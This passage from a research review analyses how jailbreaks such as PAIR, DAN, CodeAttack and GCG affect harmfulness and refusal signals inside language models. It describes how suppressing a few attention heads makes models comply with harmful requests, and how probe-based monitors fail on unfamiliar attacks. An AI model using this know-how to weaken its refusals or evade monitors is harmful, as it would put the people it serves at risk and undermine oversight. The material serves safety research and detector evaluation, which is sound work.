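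As a control, the random suffixes show that adding text to the end is not enough to cause the drop. Arditi and colleagues also looked at the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful instructions. With the adversarial suffix, these heads contributed much less, and their attention moved from the instruction to the suffix. The harmful words were still in the prompt, but these heads carried less information from them to the last token.

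The researchers note that this contrasts with Zou and colleagues' finding that adversarial suffixes left the representation of harmfulness largely unchanged. The results are compatible if suffixes weaken refusal but leave the harm signal in place. However, Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their refusal direction might itself represent something like "harm" or "danger". They also tested only one suffix on one small model.

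### Three attacks measured along two directions

In July 2026, Chua and colleagues published side-by-side measurements of harmfulness and refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They read harmfulness at the last instruction token and refusal at the end of the chat template. They attacked the models with PAIR, with DAN, which uses a persona, and with CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task. They left out optimised suffixes because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed them.

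They also measured the signals in the answer, which required new directions. The answer-side harmfulness direction is the difference between the average activations over the first 32 tokens of harmful and benign answers. The answer-side refusal direction is the corresponding difference between refusals and harmful answers. The main results for Llama 3.1 8B are as follows.

| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Signals during the answer |
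|---|---|---|---|
| DAN (persona) | High | Low | Both high |
| PAIR (iterative rewriting) | Below harmless prompts | High | Both high |
| CodeAttack (code obfuscation) | Near harmless prompts | Near harmless prompts | Both moderate |

All three rows describe successful attacks on the same model. Testing only DAN could have suggested that the harm signal persists under jailbreaks, whereas testing only PAIR or CodeAttack would have suggested the opposite.

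The three attacks separate less clearly in Qwen2.5 7B. CodeAttack prompts again look like harmless ones. But in one analysis, both DAN and PAIR show moderate to high levels of harm and refusal, while in another, PAIR pushes the harm signal below zero in both models. The two analyses use somewhat different measures, a change in projection at a chosen layer and an average cosine similarity across layers, which might explain the conflict. Until it is resolved, the clear separation of the three attacks is a finding about Llama only.

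The main figure uses one late layer, where the two prompt directions are nearly perpendicular. Chua and colleagues found the same prompt patterns for Llama across a wide range of other layers, so the choice of layer probably did not create the patterns.

The choice of answer token is a more serious concern. For each group of prompts, the figure uses the token at which the signal peaked, and a peak can be high even if the average is low. For instance, CodeAttack answers have a moderate refusal signal in the main figure for Llama, but in the averages across layers, it is negative in the late layers.

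This also matters for interpreting the strong refusal signal during DAN and PAIR answers. The answer-side refusal direction points from harmful answers towards refusals, so a harmful answer should score low on it. A brief hesitation or disclaimer could produce a high peak, but so could ordinary fluctuation.

All these measurements are correlational. For example, Chua and colleagues did not test whether restoring the harm signal in a PAIR prompt would make the model refuse.

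### Does the token position explain the disagreement?

The token position at which activations are read may explain part of the contrast between Zou and colleagues' results for suffixes and those of Arditi and colleagues, because a signal can be present at the end of the instruction and missing after the template. In the DAN results for Llama 3.1 8B, the harm signal is high at the last instruction token while the refusal signal is low at the end of the template. Two researchers who each read a different one of these positions could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same prompts.

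However, the token position at which harmfulness is measured cannot fully explain the different results. Ball et al. and Chua et al. both measured it at the last instruction token and tested persona attacks, but the signal generally fell in the first study and stayed high in the second.

Some of this difference may arise because the studies define a surviving signal differently. Ball and colleagues compared jailbroken prompts with plain harmful ones, while Chua and colleagues also showed where harmless prompts lie. In the earlier made-up example, the persona wrapper lowered the score but left it well above the harmless level, so it would be true both that attacks lower the harm signal and that the signal persists.

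The choice of layer may also matter. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most similar around the middle of the network. Ball and colleagues worked near the middle, and their harmfulness direction could induce refusals, so it may have captured some of both signals. A persona prompt that lowered only refusal would then appear to lower harmfulness. This explanation is untested, and it would not apply to Qwen2.5 7B, where the two directions do not become more alike in the middle layers.

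Ball and colleagues computed a second harmfulness direction by averaging over all the tokens in the instruction. The signal still fell at the end of the instruction, though by less in every model except MPT 7B, so the fall doesn't depend entirely on computing the direction at the final token. However, they still compared the prompts at the end of the instruction, so this check provides little evidence about whether the signal persists elsewhere in the prompt.

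### Do attack families explain it?

The results for Llama 3.1 8B are good evidence that attack families differ, because the model, layer and directions are the same for all three attacks. The distances measured by Lin and colleagues also support this, since successful PAIR prompts moved further towards harmless prompts than successful GCG or AutoDAN prompts did on all four of their models.

PAIR may plausibly stand out because it rewrites the request, whereas personas and suffixes usually just add text around it. Chua and colleagues suggest that PAIR's rewrites resemble educational or safety-minded questions. A low harm score could then be reasonable for a prompt that no longer looks harmful.

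However, jailbreak family doesn't fully explain the results either. Persona attacks gave different results in different studies, and suffixes lowered the harm signal in Ball and colleagues' experiments but changed it little in Zou and colleagues' earlier ones. Persona prompts can also differ in length, in where they put the request, and in whether they demand a particular style of answer.

Current evidence suggests that the attack family and the choice of direction both matter, but that neither alone explains the conflicting results. The missing experiment would test one set of models and attacks, include harmless requests in the same wrappers, and report both signals at both prompt positions and at several layers. Without it, the data don't support a general claim that jailbreaks suppress the harmfulness signal or that they leave it intact.

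### A refusal signal without a refusal

On Llama 3.1 8B, the PAIR prompt raises the refusal signal just before the answer begins, but the model still complies. This does not fit Chua and colleagues' own summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model processes the prompt.

This is compatible with the experiments in which Arditi and colleagues switched refusal on and off. They made models refuse harmless requests by adding, at every token position, the full difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Chua and colleagues measured the values that PAIR prompts produce on their own, at one position. A large enough addition along the direction can cause a refusal even if smaller natural values do not.

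The measurements fit several explanations and do not distinguish between them. The signal might be too weak to outweigh the model's tendency to answer. Refusal might require both harm and refusal signals, and PAIR lowers the harm signal. Or the direction might respond to something that usually accompanies refusals, such as a sensitive topic, which the rewrites keep.

The case shows that a high projection onto the refusal direction does not reliably indicate that the model is about to refuse. The direction is named for what happens when researchers add or remove it, so the name need not describe what every naturally occurring value along it means.

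### A signal that appears during the answer

An attacker can disguise a prompt in almost any way but still wants a harmful answer. Once the model starts writing one, its activations include information about its own words, and a readout can respond to those words however the request was phrased. This makes a harm signal measured during the answer robust to disguised prompts, and it may explain why DAN and PAIR look so different in the prompt and so similar during the answer.

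The signal was weaker for CodeAttack answers in both models, though still distinct from the signal for benign answers. When the answer is also disguised, for example as code, the readout may have less plain harmful text to respond to.

It is also uncertain whether the harmfulness signal that appears during the answer is the same one that was missing from the prompt. This is more plausible in Llama 3.1 8B, where the prompt and answer directions for harmfulness stay aligned in the late layers, than in Qwen2.5 7B, where their cosine similarity is only 0.31 at the late layer that Chua and colleagues examined. At that layer, Qwen's answer directions for harmfulness and refusal have a cosine similarity of 0.69, so a rise in one will usually bring a rise in the other.

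The signal appears only after the model has begun to comply, which is late for triggering a refusal because each new token continues from the ones before it. Chua and colleagues interpret their results to mean that the model detects the harm, but only after the prompt has committed it to answering. Their fine-tuning method, HARC, is designed to make the model refuse when it detects harm during its answer.

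Detecting harmful content after the model has started answering can still be useful. He et al. point out that a model can start by refusing and then drift into harmful content, a change that a reading taken only at the first token would miss. A monitor that checks the answer as the model writes it could stop the output after a sentence or two, which is soon enough if nobody has seen the harmful part yet. Without such a monitor or training to act on the signal, a model can keep writing even while its activations clearly mark the answer as harmful.

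## Attention heads that attacks suppress and heads that stay active

A layer's activations sum the outputs of many attention heads. If a jailbreak halves the harm signal in a layer, every head may have weakened a little, or a few may have become inactive while the others stayed the same. Yin and colleagues, whose paper introduced the term "robust harmful features", examined individual heads in Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B. They concluded that successful attacks suppress a small group of heads in the early layers, which lets the model comply, while heads in the middle layers stay active. They have strong evidence that suppressing the early heads causes compliance, but much weaker evidence that the middle heads detect harm.

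### Tracing the refusal direction to single heads

Yin and colleagues started from a refusal direction in a middle layer, which they found with Arditi and colleagues' method. To identify the heads that feed it, they adapted an approach from *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2025). The tracing works because a head multiplies what it reads from earlier tokens by fixed matrices. For any matrix W, input x and direction r,

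⟨Wx, r⟩ = ⟨x, Wᵀr⟩

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. The left side measures how far the head's output points along r. The right side gives the same number from the head's input, using the traced direction Wᵀr.

For example, suppose a head turns (a, b) into (2a, a + b), and the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8). The input (1, 3) becomes (2, 4), whose projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4. The traced direction is (2.0, 0.8), and the input's dot product with it is 2.0 × 1 + 0.8 × 3, which is also 4.4.

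Repeating this step from the middle layer back to the first gives every head its own refusal direction. A head's score on a prompt is the dot product of that direction and the head's output at the end of the prompt. Yin and colleagues then standardised the scores, so that 0 is the head's average on ordinary harmless instructions and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the tracing ignores the MLPs and the rescaling between layers. Their published algorithm also traces the direction back only through other heads, so it misses an early head's direct contribution to the middle layers through the residual stream. The scores are therefore best used to find candidate heads, whose importance researchers then have to confirm by intervention.

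### Sorting the heads

The attacks included GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. Yin and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the attacked version. About 10,000 attack samples yielded 176 such pairs for Llama 3 8B and 378 for Llama 2 7B.

They then sorted the heads in two stages with the overlap coefficient. A head passes the first stage if its scores on plain harmful requests and harmless ones overlap by less than 0.5. The second stage compares plain harmful requests with attacked ones. If those scores overlap by at least 0.5, the head is stable. If they overlap by less, the head is suppressed when its average falls under attack and strengthened when it rises. (The paper's names for the three groups are harmful-salient, adversarially compromised and safety-aligned heads.)

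The made-up heads below show what the sorting does and does not guarantee. All their scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and harmless requests score 0 on average.

| Head | Average, plain harmful | Average, attacked | Overlap, plain harmful and harmless | Overlap, plain harmful and attacked | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.80 | Stable |
| B | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.37 | Suppressed |
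| C | 2.0 | 3.8 | 0.32 | 0.37 | Strengthened |
| D | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | Stable |
| E | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.32 | Suppressed |

Head D counts as stable although its average score on attacked requests is almost the same as on harmless ones. Head E counts as suppressed although its score still separates attacked requests from harmless ones well. This can happen because neither stage compares attacked requests with harmless ones, as persistence requires. The categories describe how much an attack changes a head's score, so a stable head might be useless for detecting attacked requests.

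The analysis covered heads from the first layer up to the layer of the refusal direction. Yin and colleagues repeated it on Llama 3 70B, where only 40 pairs were available.

| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads analysed | 416 | 480 | 1,728 |
| Stable | 80 | 43 | 200 |
| Suppressed | 21 | 20 | 62 |
| Strengthened | 17 | 19 | 83 |

In both smaller models, more than 60% of the suppressed heads are in the first four layers, and most of the strengthened heads are in the middle layers. The pattern is similar in the 70B model.

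The counts depend heavily on the threshold. In Llama 3 8B, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves 7 suppressed heads and 8 strengthened heads, while raising it to 0.6 gives 45 and 51, respectively. The ranking of heads by overlap barely changes when Yin and colleagues vary how much they smooth the score distributions. Attacks therefore seem to affect heads to varying degrees, with no natural boundary between the groups.

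The attack set also contains only successful attacks. Some heads might be suppressed during failed attacks too, in which case their suppression would not explain why particular attacks work.

### Weakening the suppressed heads

To test whether the suppressed heads matter, Yin and colleagues weakened them as the models processed harmful requests with no jailbreak. Both models had refused essentially all of these requests before the change. With eight heads weakened, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 95.0% of the requests and Llama 2 7B to 81.6%. Weakening the whole group raised these rates to 99.5% and 83.7%. Weakening equally large sets of random heads produced rates of only 4.0% and 10.2%.

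The random-head control makes it unlikely that the models complied merely because the intervention disrupted them. The answers in the paper's examples also stay coherent and on topic, though Yin and colleagues did not run capability benchmarks. A stricter control would have weakened the stable heads, which also distinguish harmful from harmless requests. Without it, the experiment shows that the suppressed heads matter more than typical heads, but not that they matter more than other heads involved in refusal.

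In Llama 3 70B, weakening eight heads had almost no effect. It took about 40 to go from the 6% baseline to 97%, in a test of only 50 requests. Those 40 are about 2.3% of the heads analysed, close to the 1.9% for the 8B model.

These experiments show that suppressing a few heads is enough to make a model comply, but not that real attacks succeed this way. Yin and colleagues say that attacks may work in other ways. Restoring the suppressed heads' normal output during a successful attack would be a more direct test. If the model then refused, the suppression would have been necessary for that attack to succeed.

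*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) offers some indirect support. It likewise argues that existing jailbreaks succeed by bypassing or manipulating a few critical heads. Its proposed training method spreads safety behaviour across many more heads, and the resulting models withstood several mainstream attacks considerably better. This result would be expected if attacks exploit the concentration of safety behaviour in a few heads, although the safety training could also have helped in other ways. In *Jailbreak Defense in LLM via Attention Head Analysis and Selective Intervention* (2025), Arai, Shibahara and colleagues also identified heads that influence whether a response is harmful or safe, in order to build a defence.

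### How much of the signal survives

In the paper's measurements, attacks partly weaken the middle-layer signal, although the word "robust" in the title could suggest otherwise. The table gives the average absolute activation of middle-layer heads for plain harmful requests, for successful attacks, and for the same attacks after Yin and colleagues removed the strengthened heads' contribution.

| Model | Plain harmful | Attacked | Attacked, strengthened heads removed |
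|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.397 | 0.222 | 0.181 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0086 | 0.0062 | 0.0053 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.0045 | 0.0040 | 0.0034 |

Attacks reduce activation to 56% of its level on plain prompts in Llama 2 7B and 72% in Llama 3 8B. Removing the strengthened heads then reduces the remaining activation by only 18% and 14%, respectively. Yin and colleagues don't report a comparison with removing the same number of random heads, so some of this reduction may not be specific to the strengthened heads.

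The measurements include no harmless requests, so it is unclear how much of the surviving activation is related to harm. If harmless requests averaged 0.05 in Llama 2 7B, a value of 0.222 would mean that about half the difference between harmful and harmless requests had survived. If they averaged 0.20, almost none of that difference would have survived.

Absolute values cause another problem, since they count activation against refusal the same as activation towards it. Two heads at +0.3 and −0.3 have an average absolute activation of 0.3, yet their contributions cancel. Yin and colleagues found that attacks polarise the heads, making some strongly positive and others strongly negative, so a high average absolute activation could accompany a weak overall refusal signal.

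In one version of the abstract, Yin and colleagues wrote that attacks "do not eliminate safety features". In the published paper, they make the weaker claim that attacks "do not comprehensively eliminate" these features, which fits the measurements better.

### Do the strengthened heads respond to harm or to the wrapper?

In a plain-language summary for the conference, Yin and colleagues write that some components "continue to recognize that the request is harmful" during a jailbreak. But they traced a refusal direction, not a harmfulness direction, and read the heads at a position where, according to Zhao and colleagues, activations mostly encode refusal. The remaining activation could therefore be a refusal signal too weak to stop the answer, without any separate recognition of harm. Tracing a harmfulness direction from the last instruction token would help distinguish these possibilities.

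The study's own analysis of individual tokens raises a more serious difficulty. A head's score is the sum of contributions from separate tokens, so researchers can divide it between the words of the original request and the words that the attack added. The median contribution from the request's words was within 0.15 standard deviations of zero for both the suppressed and the strengthened heads, while the median from the attack's words was about −1.5 for the suppressed heads and +1.5 for the strengthened ones.

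The wrapper thus made the strengthened heads more active. Yin and colleagues argue that this response sustains the model's internal safety signal. It is equally plausible that these heads detect unusual framing, such as elaborate role-play or a string of odd tokens, and would respond similarly to a harmless request in the same wrapper. The mechanistic experiments compare attacked requests only with plain harmful and plain harmless ones, so they don't include the wrapped harmless requests that could show which interpretation is right.

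The token analysis does not prove the wrapper interpretation. When the wrapper comes after the harmful request, earlier layers may already have copied information from the request to the wrapper's tokens, so a head's contribution from those tokens can reflect the request. The request and wrapper are also hard to separate for PAIR, which rewrites the original words.

This objection applies less to the result for the suppressed heads. If a wrapper suppresses certain heads and this makes the model comply, the heads are important because they affect the answer, and it matters little whether they represent harm, refusal or something else. There is no comparable behavioural result for the strengthened heads, because Yin and colleagues removed them only during attacks that had already succeeded and measured only the activations.

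### A detector built on the surviving activations

If internal signals of harm persist during an attack, a detector should be able to read them. Yin and colleagues built one that projects component outputs onto the refusal direction, averages the highest standardised scores, and flags the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold. They call it training-free because it adjusts no weights, but it uses labelled prompts to choose the components, how many to average, and the threshold.

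The detector uses far more than the strengthened heads. For Llama 3 8B, it averages 875 of 1,055 candidate components. The model has only 1,024 attention heads, so the candidates must include other components, although the method's description mentions only heads. If the detector succeeds, that would show that the activations contain useful information about harm, but not that the 17 strengthened heads supply it.

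Yin and colleagues tested the detector on ten datasets and compared it with dedicated safety classifiers, including the one from *WildGuard* (2024), and with each model's own refusals, counting a refusal as a "harmful" verdict. The table reports F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful prompts that are flagged). Each cell gives the score for refusals, then for the detector. The overall score weights each dataset by size, and the other columns show the three datasets of adversarial prompts.

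| Model | All ten datasets | HarmBench-Adversarial | SALAD-Bench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.470 / 0.853 | 0.737 / 0.916 | 0.270 / 0.976 | 0.515 / 0.886 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.514 / 0.816 | 0.771 / 0.931 | 0.393 / 0.941 | 0.574 / 0.837 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.519 / 0.798 | 0.766 / 0.925 | 0.415 / 0.966 | 0.552 / 0.854 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.664 / 0.752 | 0.832 / 0.797 | 0.581 / 0.649 | 0.885 / 0.880 |
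| Llama 3 8B | 0.797 / 0.888 | 0.864 / 0.891 | 0.887 / 0.964 | 0.888 / 0.943 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.506 / 0.860 | 0.565 / 0.901 | 0.437 / 0.985 | 0.483 / 0.907 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.470 / 0.847 | 0.666 / 0.929 | 0.322 / 0.986 | 0.606 / 0.884 |

The detector does much better than refusal for Gemma and Qwen. For Llama 2 7B, one of the two models in which Yin and colleagues studied the heads most closely, it does slightly worse than refusal on two of the three adversarial datasets. Wherever the detector does better, the activations contain information that the model's refusals do not reflect. The prompts that refusal missed were not necessarily all successful jailbreaks, since a model can also answer some of them while correctly identifying their content.

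Overall, the Llama 3 8B detector scored 0.888 and the WildGuard classifier 0.880. But WildGuard scored higher on all three adversarial datasets, with 0.922, 0.970 and 0.978. The detector's overall lead came from other datasets, most clearly ToxicChat, a collection of real user conversations. SALAD-Bench and ToxicChat heavily influence the overall score because they supply about 39% and 20% of the prompts.

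### Which harmless prompts the detector faced

A detector could score well on adversarial datasets just by flagging wrappers if the harmless prompts have none. Yin and colleagues state that every dataset contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, but they do not say in their appendix where the harmless halves of SALAD-Bench and HarmBench-Adversarial came from or whether they include wrapped requests.

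WildJailbreak looks more promising. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced it, reports that its evaluation data include 2,000 harmful adversarial prompts and 210 harmless prompts that resemble the attacks in form, each of which at least three people judged harmless. The total of 2,210 matches the number Yin and colleagues list, which suggests that they used the whole set and that it was not balanced after all.

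The imbalance makes the choice of metric crucial. Yin and colleagues say they report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. On a balanced dataset, a model that never refuses has a macro-F1 of 0.33, and a model can score lower only if it refuses harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. Yet in the table, Gemma 2 2B's refusals score 0.270 on SALAD-Bench, and Qwen 14B's score 0.322. A likely explanation is that the reported figures are F1 for the harmful class alone.

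If so, a detector that flagged every prompt in WildJailbreak would score 0.95, higher than this detector scored on any of the seven models. The WildJailbreak figures would then provide no evidence that it can avoid flagging harmless requests in a jailbreak wrapper. If the figures are macro-F1, flagging everything would score below 0.5, and Llama 3 8B's 0.943 would be strong evidence that it can. Reporting the share of the 210 harmless prompts that the detector flagged would settle the question.

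On WildGuard's own test set, which focuses on difficult adversarial prompts, the Llama 3 8B detector scored 0.820, only slightly above the 0.799 for the model's own refusals. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that safety systems often wrongly refuse, the detector correctly passed 41.8%, compared with 32.9% for the model's own refusals. It also did better than two other training-free methods, but still flagged the other 58% of these harmless prompts.

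An example in the appendix is evidence to the contrary. In a role-play prompt designed to obtain a copyrighted film script, words such as "script" and "movie" raised the detector's score in all three models examined, while the role-play wording had mixed effects. On that prompt, at least, the detector responded to the request as well as to the role-play wording.

### Refusal that disappears after reasoning

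Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gives a refusal signal more time to appear and then disappear. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked such a signal in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*. (This is Qingyu Yin, not the Yanchen Yin of the jailbreak study.) They trained a linear probe on activations from the end of the reasoning, using harmful prompts that the models refused and harmless prompts that they answered. They then applied the probe at every token position from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

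In several poorly aligned models, the refusal score rose during the reasoning and levelled off at about the same height as in well-aligned models, then fell abruptly over the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning. Yin, Leong and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Models that did well on safety tests, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, had little or no cliff. The cliff was larger in deeper layers. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the cliff shrank and the models refused more often.

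The cliff appears on plain harmful requests as well as jailbreaks, so a model can lose a refusal signal without an attack. Yin, Leong and colleagues interpret the high score before the drop as evidence that the model recognised the harm. The probe cannot establish this, because all its refused examples were harmful and all its answered examples were harmless, so its score may mix harmfulness with refusal. They also trained the probe at the end of the reasoning, so its score in the middle may mean something slightly different.

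To explain the drop, the researchers fed each head's output at the final tokens into the probe separately. A small fraction of heads, scattered through the deeper layers, pushed the score strongly towards compliance. When the researchers switched off 3% of the heads, harmful answers fell below 10% on both plain and adversarial requests. Two of the vulnerable models had originally given harmful answers to 31% and 32% of the plain requests.

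This experiment starts from a model that complies and makes compliance rarer, a direction the jailbreak study did not test. However, the researchers describe no random-head control, and they count every answer that is not harmful as a refusal, though some answers may only have become less coherent. They warn that removing many heads can make text generation collapse, so they tested the answers only after removing fewer heads.

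They also used the cliff to choose training data, selecting the 700 examples, out of about 40,000 safety examples, for which the refusal score dropped most. Fine-tuning on these reduced harmful answers to between 3% and 6% on two benchmarks, compared with 1% to 2.5% after training on the full set. The small number of examples fits the idea that the models could already identify most harmful requests and needed to learn to act on that. But the baselines did not include 700 randomly chosen examples, so a small amount of almost any safety data might have worked nearly as well.

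### Comparing the two groups of heads

Both studies found that a few percent of attention heads can have a large effect on whether a model complies. In the jailbreak study, the attack suppresses heads that normally support refusal, while the reasoning study found other heads that are active and make refusal less likely. Under the simple rule that a model refuses when h − t is above 0.5, the jailbreak lowers h, while the reasoning model's heads raise t.

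The two studies also found the heads in different places, one in early layers and the other in deeper layers. Their methods may explain some of this difference. Yanchen Yin and colleagues stopped their analysis at a middle layer, so they could not have found suppression in later ones. Their tracing also left out a head's direct contribution to the residual stream, which is all that Qingyu Yin and colleagues measured. Measuring only that contribution would miss an early head that influences refusal by changing what later heads do.

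*When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also links certain attention heads to cases where stronger reasoning makes a model less safe. This makes it more plausible that heads matter in reasoning models, but does not show when a model settles on an answer.

The cliff may not mark the point at which the outcome is settled. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four open-source reasoning models and found that fixing the chain of thought greatly reduced the variation in whether a model refused. In distilled models, which learn from the reasoning of a stronger model, small differences in the opening sentence could fully determine the outcome. These results are compatible with a refusal signal that stays high until the last few tokens if the heads at the end of the reasoning attend to what the model wrote earlier. The opening sentence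 could then settle the outcome long before the probe's score falls.

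## Testing probes and sparse autoencoder features on unfamiliar attacks

Most of the directions, heads and detectors described so far come from experiments on well-known attacks and public datasets. A deployed monitor must also handle attacks that nobody had thought of when it was trained. Researchers simulate this by training a readout on some attacks or datasets and testing it on others. Readouts that look almost perfect in ordinary tests usually do much worse in these, though the size of the drop depends on what researchers hold out and how they score the results.

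### Random splits and held-out groups

In an ordinary test, researchers pool and shuffle their prompts, then train on most of them and test on the rest, so the same datasets and attack methods appear in both training and testing. Suppose the pool contains 1,000 harmful requests in role-play wrappers and 1,000 harmless office emails. A probe or feature that detects only role-play will classify every test prompt correctly. But it will miss harmful questions asked directly and flag harmless role-play.

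In a held-out test, researchers train the readout without a whole group of prompts, such as one attack method or one dataset, and then test it on that group. A low score might mean only that those prompts are hard to classify. To check this, researchers compare the result with a random split, where the same kind of readout is trained on other prompts from the same source. If it does well there, difficulty doesn't explain the low score.

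The conclusion also depends on which group researchers leave out. Holding out an attack method while keeping the same underlying requests tests whether the readout still works when those requests are wrapped or rewritten in a new way. If researchers hold out a dataset instead, the requests, formatting and topics change at once.

### Predicting whether a new attack will succeed

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. They report 10,800 jailbreak attempts, although 35 times 300 is 10,500. They ran the attempts on five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and an automated judge labelled each attempt a success or a failure. They then trained probes to predict this label from the activations at the last token of the prompt.

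These probes predict whether an attack succeeds, not whether a prompt is harmful. Every prompt in the dataset contains a harmful request, so a perfect harm detector would label them all the same. Half the attacks in the data Kirch and colleagues used were successes and half were failures, so that detector would predict success correctly 50% of the time.

When the data was split randomly into training and test sets, the probes were more than 80% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B, and at least 70% accurate for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 7B. Kirch and colleagues then trained ten sets of probes on the ten most successful attacks, leaving a different attack out of each set. On the attack left out of training, average accuracy was typically below 70%, many probes did worse than guessing, and only a few exceeded 80%. The exception was Ministral, whose probes transferred more consistently.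 Kirch and colleagues describe it as a model without safety fine-tuning.

A probe could produce this pattern just by recognising the attack method, because some methods work far more often than others. On Ministral, the median method succeeded 26% of the time and the best one more than 90%. Suppose one method succeeds on 90 of 100 requests and another on 10 of 100. A probe that predicts success for every prompt using the first method and failure for every prompt using the second will be right 90% of the time. It will have no basis for a prediction about a method missing from its training data.

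Kirch and colleagues conclude instead that different jailbreaks exploit distinct, non-linear features. Their evidence comes partly from interventions in which they used the probes to guide changes to the activations as the models processed 100 plain harmful requests. The models became more or less likely to comply, as the probes predicted, and non-linear probes produced larger and more reliable effects than linear ones. The probes must therefore have found something that influences compliance.

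The interventions used probes trained on all the attack methods together, so they don't show that each method has its own feature. The evidence that the features are non-linear is also indirect. Linear and non-linear probes differed only modestly in accuracy, and the non-linear interventions adjusted the size of the change to each input, while the linear ones used a fixed size. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes could not detect. The finding that the probes transfer poorly is well supported, so a monitor that relies on such probes could give misleading predictions about a new attack.

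### Holding out whole datasets

Recognising harmful requests might be easier than predicting which attacks succeed. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested probes that separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. "Malicious" is broader here than "harmful" because it includes attempts to extract hidden system information and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that an AI agent processes, such as emails. A probe can therefore miss some malicious prompts without missing any harmful content.

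The table compares ordinary cross-validation, in which every dataset contributes to both training and testing, with a test that holds out one dataset at a time. The figures are AUROCs for separating malicious from harmless prompts.

| Model | Ordinary cross-validation | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
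| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin puts the overestimate at 8.0 to 16.5 points, though the rounded figures for the smallest model imply 16.9. For Llama, the difference means that the probe puts 8.8% of malicious–harmless pairs in the wrong order instead of 0.4%, or 22 times as many.

Eleven of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe can get the label right just by identifying the dataset. This cannot explain the whole overestimate, because five datasets that contain both classes still had an average gap of 12.5 points.

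Individual results varied widely around the averages. The Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench when Fomin held that dataset out, but only 42.8% of HarmBench, although both are collections of harmful requests. It caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections, while the probe for Qwen3.5 2B caught none. The best token position also varied. Reading at the end of the chat template raised the Llama probe's detection rate from 43% to 65% on HarmBench, but lowered it from 71% to 29% on a dataset of injections in emails.

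Some of these failures may come from the threshold or from differences in scale between probes. A different probe scores each held-out dataset, but the overall AUROC ranks all the scores together. If one probe generally gives lower scores, the overall AUROC can fall even when that probe ranks its own prompts well.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, avoided some of this problem by ranking each dataset's malicious prompts against the same fixed pool of harmless ones. On HarmBench, a Llama 3.1 8B probe achieved an AUROC of about 0.81. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different training data, but it suggests that a probe can miss more than half of a dataset's malicious prompts at its default threshold and still rank most of the dataset's prompts above harmless ones.

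### Instruction patterns and trigger words

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) investigated what probes might detect instead of harm. They trained probes on one harmless dataset, Alpaca, and one malicious dataset. In seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, the probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new prompts from the same two datasets. On other datasets, they detected between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% of those in AdvBench. They also correctly labelled 79.2% to 95.2% of the harmless prompts in a third dataset, Dolly, so they were labelling most unfamiliar prompts harmless.

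Fomin's probe for Llama 3.1 8B scored 90.8% on AdvBench, while the better of Wang and colleagues' two probes for the same model scored 41.7%. Fomin trained on all the other datasets in the benchmark, while Wang and colleagues used only two. This more varied training set probably explains much of the difference, although the studies also used different classifiers. Wang and colleagues' results are therefore a poor guide to how well the best available probes perform. Their controls are more informative because they show which properties of a prompt can mislead a probe.

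For the main control, a language model replaced the harmful content of each malicious prompt with something harmless but kept the sentence structure. A question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. A probe that detects harm should classify these cleaned prompts as harmless, but the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the cleaned prompts across three models and four malicious datasets. Wang and colleagues then had the language model reword the cleaned prompts without changing their meaning. The table gives the results for AdvBench, with flagging rates calculated from the shares of prompts that the probes called harmless.

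| Model | Accuracy on original prompts | Cleaned prompts flagged | Reworded cleaned prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |

Rewording alone eliminated most of the false alarms, which is strong evidence that the probes respond to instruction patterns, the typical phrasing and structure of prompts in the malicious datasets.

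However, the researchers reworded only the harmless versions, not the original harmful requests. If the probes had stopped flagging reworded harmful requests too, they would have been relying almost entirely on phrasing. If they had kept flagging them, they would have been responding to harm as well.

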